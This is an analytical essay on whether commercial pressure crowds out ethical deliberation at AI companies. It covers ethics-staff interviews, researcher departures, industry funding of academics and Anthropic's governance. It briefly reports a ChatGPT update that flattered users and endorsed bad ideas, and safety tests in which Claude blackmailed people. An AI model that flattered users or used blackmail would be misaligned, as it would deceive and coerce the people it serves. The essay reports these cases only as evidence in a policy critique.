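In this argument, ethical deliberation means asking whether to build something and for whom, which is different from reducing the risks of a product the company has already decided to build. Suppose a developer plans a chatbot companion for teenagers. Staff who test how it responds to talk of self-harm and add filters are reducing risk. To deliberate, they would have to ask whether teenagers should have an artificial friend at all, and the company would have to be willing to accept "no" as an answer.

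The critique has four premises:

1. A company that sells AI has to keep releasing products that customers and investors want.
2. Deliberation takes time and sometimes ends in a decision not to build something profitable.
3. When an ethical objection and a product conflict, the product usually wins.
4. Without the commercial pressure, the company would have deliberated more.

The argument fails without the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. If a company never let ethical objections stop anything, there was nothing for commercial pressure to crowd out.

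*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) states the first premise very strongly, claiming that for-profit companies must put profit first "by definition". This is wrong as a statement of law, because American courts let directors give up some profit for reasons they can defend, and public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI must also weigh a public purpose. The premise is more convincing as economics, since Anthropic has $895 billion in spending commitments to cover. But while those commitments oblige it to sell a lot of AI, they don't oblige it to sell any particular product.

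The second premise holds mainly for harms to people who aren't customers and harms that appear years later, because a company already has a commercial reason to avoid other harms.

Most of the research is about the third premise. Ethical objections could fail because staff have too little time, lack the authority to say no, or work for a company that treats ethics as risk management. Outside researchers might also not raise objections because they depend on company money.

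### Too little time

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One recalled product teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." The teams were short of time rather than hostile to her. Company leaders often set launch deadlines with investors' expectations in mind.

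Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, just before release. Ethics staff had better experiences when a team came to them with an idea, because their advice could still change the project. This timing largely determines how much work is lost if deliberation leads a team to drop an idea. After a week of meetings, the team loses almost nothing, but if 20 people have already worked on the idea for six months, it loses ten person-years of work. A company that consults its ethics staff late will feel that it has no time even when its schedule is generous.

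Incentives help explain why teams don't raise ethical questions sooner. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 American product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. One manager said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". Of those surveyed, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looks like. Commercial pressure could explain the missing incentives, but much of the confusion would probably remain without it. Most respondents worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail, so the figures mainly describe companies that use AI rather than the developers that train it.

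### No authority to say no

The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study generally couldn't require changes before a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". The staff relied on persuasion instead. One would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting results to it. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

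These accounts may not be typical. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than their colleagues, or just less afraid to talk.

Other staff tend to think product managers decide what gets released, but the managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw their role as upholding standards that senior leaders set. Some managers assumed that another team had already approved the AI tools they used. If ethics staff wait for product managers to act on an objection, and product managers assume someone else already has, the objection can go unaddressed even though nobody rejected it.

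Survey respondents whose leaders had committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of having adopted a given responsible practice. A company policy on generative AI was associated with 14 times the odds of adversarial testing, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. The paper's abstract describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42% of those with one did, which is 8.5 times the percentage. The survey also can't show that policies caused the testing, because companies that take safety seriously tend to have both.

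#### People who left

Several senior researchers and managers have left AI companies after disputes over ethics or safety. The table gives both sides. Its information on the 2026 departures comes from CNN, and Jan Leike's words come from *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

| Who left | Their account | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Google fired her in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models | She set conditions for staying, and Google accepted her resignation. The paper ignored relevant research |
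| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | She had "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy | OpenAI had said in January that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | He had seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving | Anthropic was grateful for his work, and noted that he wasn't its head of safety |
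| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, reported in February 2026 | She had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and called OpenAI's accusation against her "absolutely false" | OpenAI fired her for discriminating against a male employee, not for any issue she had raised |

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed two months after Gebru left, saying that Mitchell had broken its security rules. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) treats Gebru's case as evidence that technology companies punish employees who raise concerns. It gives only her side, and her account of how she left still conflicts with Google's. Both sides agree that Google's managers objected to the paper, which criticised a technology the company was developing. But the dispute was about publication, so it doesn't show that the Ethical AI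 team could ever have stopped Google from building a language model.

Leike's case is closer to crowding out because OpenAI had promised the team he led a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team was meant to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that it never received that much computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance staff that April, estimated to Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI remained by August. He acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Leike went to Anthropic, which also sells AI, so he evidently didn't think that commerce made safety work impossible.

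Hitzig's objection was the clearest example of deliberation, because she asked what the product was for. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs when they thought it had no ulterior motive. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them. OpenAI introduced the advertisements anyway. Sharma's letter is too vague to support a specific charge against Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell who is right about Beiermeister without seeing the evidence behind the accusation.

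CNN also mentions a report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, which was supposed to promote the company's goal of benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, according to TechCrunch. Routine reorganisations were one of the main problems for the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study.

Resignations show which disputes were serious enough for someone to quit, but they are a poor measure of how often companies overrule ethical objections, because staff who win an argument rarely write publicly about it. The economist Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI, like Gebru's from Google, was also about what the company would publish rather than what it would build.

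### When ethics becomes risk management

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had taken it on themselves. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Many said that technology companies grow so fast that they are very large before they become well organised. By then the conversation is about avoiding losses rather than doing the right thing. In 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that AI products could raise ethical challenges that might hurt its revenue.

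A manager who thinks this way asks how a failure would hurt the company, but nobody has to ask whether the product is worth having if it works perfectly. Hitzig's worry about advertising is an example, because an advertisement that exploits a user's loneliness may be working as intended.

Ethics staff sometimes deliberately adopt the language of risk and quality. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and offered to help them make a better product instead. This is probably a good tactic for harms that are also product defects, such as a model that recognises some people's faces worse than others'. It doesn't help when the best answer is to leave AI out of a feature, which several interviewees had encountered.

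Ethics work in industry has grown a lot since these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI at companies. In the early studies, lone advocates improvised tests for bias, often after a public scandal. Since 2023, studies have more often found specialist jobs, regular procedures and internal audits. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development.

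Companies hired more people to do ethics work as AI became more profitable, so commercial pressure did not simply displace ethics. But the practices that Deng and colleagues trace in most detail are tests for bias, explanations of what models do, and documentation, which mainly make a planned product safer. Companies consult users more than they used to, but usually after settling the main features. Smith and colleagues asked about eight responsible practices, none of which was deciding not to build something. Researchers, too, mostly measure risk reduction.

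Some teams, however, now ask which groups a system might harm while they are still defining the problem. One of the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed had turned the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for rejecting business customers. Such deliberation about whom to build for can cost a company sales.

The apparent progress in the review may partly come from researchers finding more interviewees at companies with established ethics teams, since two-thirds of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has such a team, though their finding that companies give ethics work low priority is not favorable to their employer.

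### Who pays the outside researchers?

The best-known machine learning papers rarely addressed the ethical questions that university researchers could ask but company staff can't. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, taken from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Only 15 explained how the work would meet a social need, and 98 didn't mention that it might do harm. Papers that improved methods for identifying people in images didn't mention surveillance.

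These papers rarely mentioned harm even before company authors became common. At most two of the older papers mentioned it, and three quarters of the older papers had no company author. The share with a company author rose from 24% to 55% over the decade, and company money may have helped the omission persist as the technology became more powerful. The sample ends just before one of the two conferences, NeurIPS, began asking authors for a statement of broader impact in 2020.

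In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had received grants or awards from large technology companies. All but one had some financial tie to these companies when student fellowships and past jobs were included.

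These figures are less damning than they look, because companies don't seem to have singled out their potential critics. The study's tables show that companies directly funded 58% of the AI researchers whose funding was known (48 of 83), the same share as among those who had published on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can shape research even if companies don't intend it to, because researchers learn which proposals get funded. They don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone.

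More recent data suggest that universities have other sources of money. Gnewuch and Ruas found that companies funded 10% of papers at ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. They counted only funding that papers acknowledged, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties over a researcher's whole career. Company-funded papers did have more influence, with about 12% highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

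Companies can also change what the public hears without corrupting anyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call one way of doing this "industrial selection". Suppose ten honest researchers each publish one paper a year on why people spread false claims online. Five blame platform design and five blame users. If a platform funds the five who blame users, and the money lets them publish twice as much, two-thirds of the papers will blame users, even though no researcher has changed their mind.

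Bak-Coleman and colleagues' clearest example of how a study's design matters is a comparison of two social media studies. Meta's researchers had reported a benefit to users' well-being at a lenient statistical threshold, which accepts a 10% chance of a false positive. A later collaboration with academics tested whether leaving the platform changed votes in the 2020 election. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% (p = 0.015), but the researchers treated the result as not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The correction is good practice, but a reader who compares the two studies will think the evidence for benefits is stronger than the evidence for political effects.

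Disclosing ties to industry would help readers judge such work, but researchers don't always do it. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a prominent article on AI policy had seventeen authors, and five of them, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, hadn't disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

Money explains only part of the neglect, though. Outside researchers also lack the developers' usage logs, as Strauss and colleagues pointed out, and a public grant doesn't give them access.

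### The critics of 2026

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reported that on October 30 he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that institutions, especially international ones, are needed to put them into practice.

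This diagnosis differs from crowding out. If companies already know the principles, more deliberation inside them would achieve little, and the remedy is an outside body with the power to enforce a decision. The research on ethics staff partly supports him, because companies have found it much easier to publish principles than to act on them. But people who agree on fairness can still disagree about whether teenagers should have chatbot companions, so deliberation is still needed even when the principles are known. The Pope also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Judging by Smith and colleagues' interviews, responsibility can get lost between departments without any change in the law.

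On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement's main charge was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

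The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some are safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but the charge doesn't depend on his word. Dario Amodei has called for slower development, and Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

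Anthropic fits the crowding-out argument poorly because its leaders deliberate about these dangers constantly and in public. The signatories complain that this deliberation makes too little difference to what the company builds.

### The case for deploying anyway

Developers can reasonably answer that some harms appear only when people use a product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in small trials had liked the new version. A committee debating whether to build a chatbot would probably not have predicted this fault. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which users found problems that a company's own testers might have missed.

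But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, and the company went ahead because the numbers were favourable. A little more deliberation could have prevented the harm. Learning by deployment also works best when harm appears quickly and the company can undo it. Neither condition holds when a child becomes dependent on a chatbot over several years, or when anyone can download a model's weights.

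The company must also be willing to act on what it learns. Leaked documents show that Meta's staff worried as early as 2017 about children who lied about their age to use its virtual-reality products, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Four employees later told Congress that Meta had deleted evidence of harm to children. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

A second reply is that sales pay for safety research. Researchers need the strongest models to study how they fail, and universities can't afford to train them. METR raised $71 million in six months, which is about nine hours of Anthropic's revenue. A developer that spends even 1% of its revenue on safety can therefore do work that nobody outside could pay for. Some of this work, such as tests in which Claude blackmailed people, has given critics their best evidence.

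The reply shows that a company can afford safety research, but not that it will choose to fund it. Leike's team at OpenAI reportedly didn't get the computing power it had been promised, even though the company's sales were growing fast. The research that companies do fund also tends to be aimed at making products safer. It supports ethical deliberation only indirectly, by producing evidence that someone could use to argue against a product.

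Anthropic relies mostly on a third reply, that a careful company at the frontier can raise everyone's standards. If careful developers withdrew, customers would buy from the others, and governments would hear only from companies that care less. Anthropic published a policy on severe risks in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had such a policy. OpenAI also announced embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did.

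Governments deserve some of the credit, since sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord called for outside auditors. Copying can also spread mistakes. Metcalf and colleagues warned in 2019 that technology companies were imitating one another's responses to scandals and would end up with the same blind spots. Less careful companies can also influence more careful ones, as when Anthropic cited such rivals as a reason to drop its commitment to pause. The reply is convincing for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a policy. It is much less convincing for restraint that reduces sales, because rivals have a strong reason not to copy it.

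### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders tried to protect such decisions from shareholders. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, after the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders can't outvote them on those matters.

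This structure gives Anthropic strong protection against a shareholder revolt, but the company still needs capital, staff and customers. If it cancelled a profitable product on ethical grounds, investors couldn't replace the board in response. They could still sell their shares, and if the price halved, Anthropic would have to issue twice as many new shares to raise the same amount. Employees who own shares would also lose money, and some might leave.

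The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their votes. This weakens their personal motive to put profit first, although the remaining fifth is still worth a great deal. It also means they will bear less of the financial loss if they use their power badly.

The trust is the main check on the founders, because a board whose majority the trust had chosen could dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's history suggests that dismissing one would be hard, because staff and investors might follow the person dismissed. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three directors who had focused on the safety of future AI lost their seats, according to Goldman.

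The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so the protection depends on the rules for amending it. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. As long as three stay, public shareholders can't remove them.

Courts offer some help, mainly to investors. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million worth of its shares if that is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. At the offer price of $83, $2 million worth was about 24,000 shares. The people the purpose is meant to benefit can't bring that suit unless they own enough stock. Regulators can enforce particular laws, and METR can publish its conclusions, but neither can remove a founder.

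Anthropic's structure therefore allows its founders to put ethics before profit but doesn't require them to. Its effect depends on whether they choose to, and they are the ones who made the company's large spending commitments.

### Was there anything to crowd out?

If ethics workers can't stop a launch today, interviews from a single point in time can't show whether they lost that power to commercial pressure or never had it. Researchers would need to compare how often ethical objections stopped projects before and after the pressure increased.

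Suppose a company considered 50 proposals a year. If ethical objections stopped five a year before it had products to sell and one a year afterwards, that would suggest crowding out. If they stopped one a year in both periods, ethical objections never had much influence. Researchers would also need to know what was proposed, because staff may stop suggesting doubtful projects once they expect a refusal, and fewer refusals could then mean that ethical deliberation was working.

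OpenAI's history partly supports the idea of crowding out. It held back its full GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019, when it had no products to sell, and later promised Leike's team computing power that it reportedly didn't deliver. But GPT-2 is only one case, and that decision was about releasing a model OpenAI had already built. By contrast, people interviewed by Metcalf and colleagues suggested that technology companies begin to discuss ethics only once they are confident of surviving. In that case, early commercial pressure had little deliberation to displace, and later success paid for the ethics staff. Both patterns could be true of different companies, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a stated mission and most technology companies don't.

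The best evidence would be dated records of the projects companies abandoned and why. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so the public record probably understates how much ethics influences their decisions. An embedded evaluator could count these decisions without revealing the products. The evaluator could also check whether the person who raised an objection could enforce it or needed an executive's agreement.

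Anthropic's stock market listing allows a before-and-after comparison. If the company abandons fewer projects on ethical grounds in the two years after November 2026 than in the two years before, investors' expectations would be one possible cause. Another would be the attacks by AI agents that summer, which also changed what Anthropic considers safe to build. OpenAI has put off its own listing until at least 2027, so for a while it could serve as an imperfect control.
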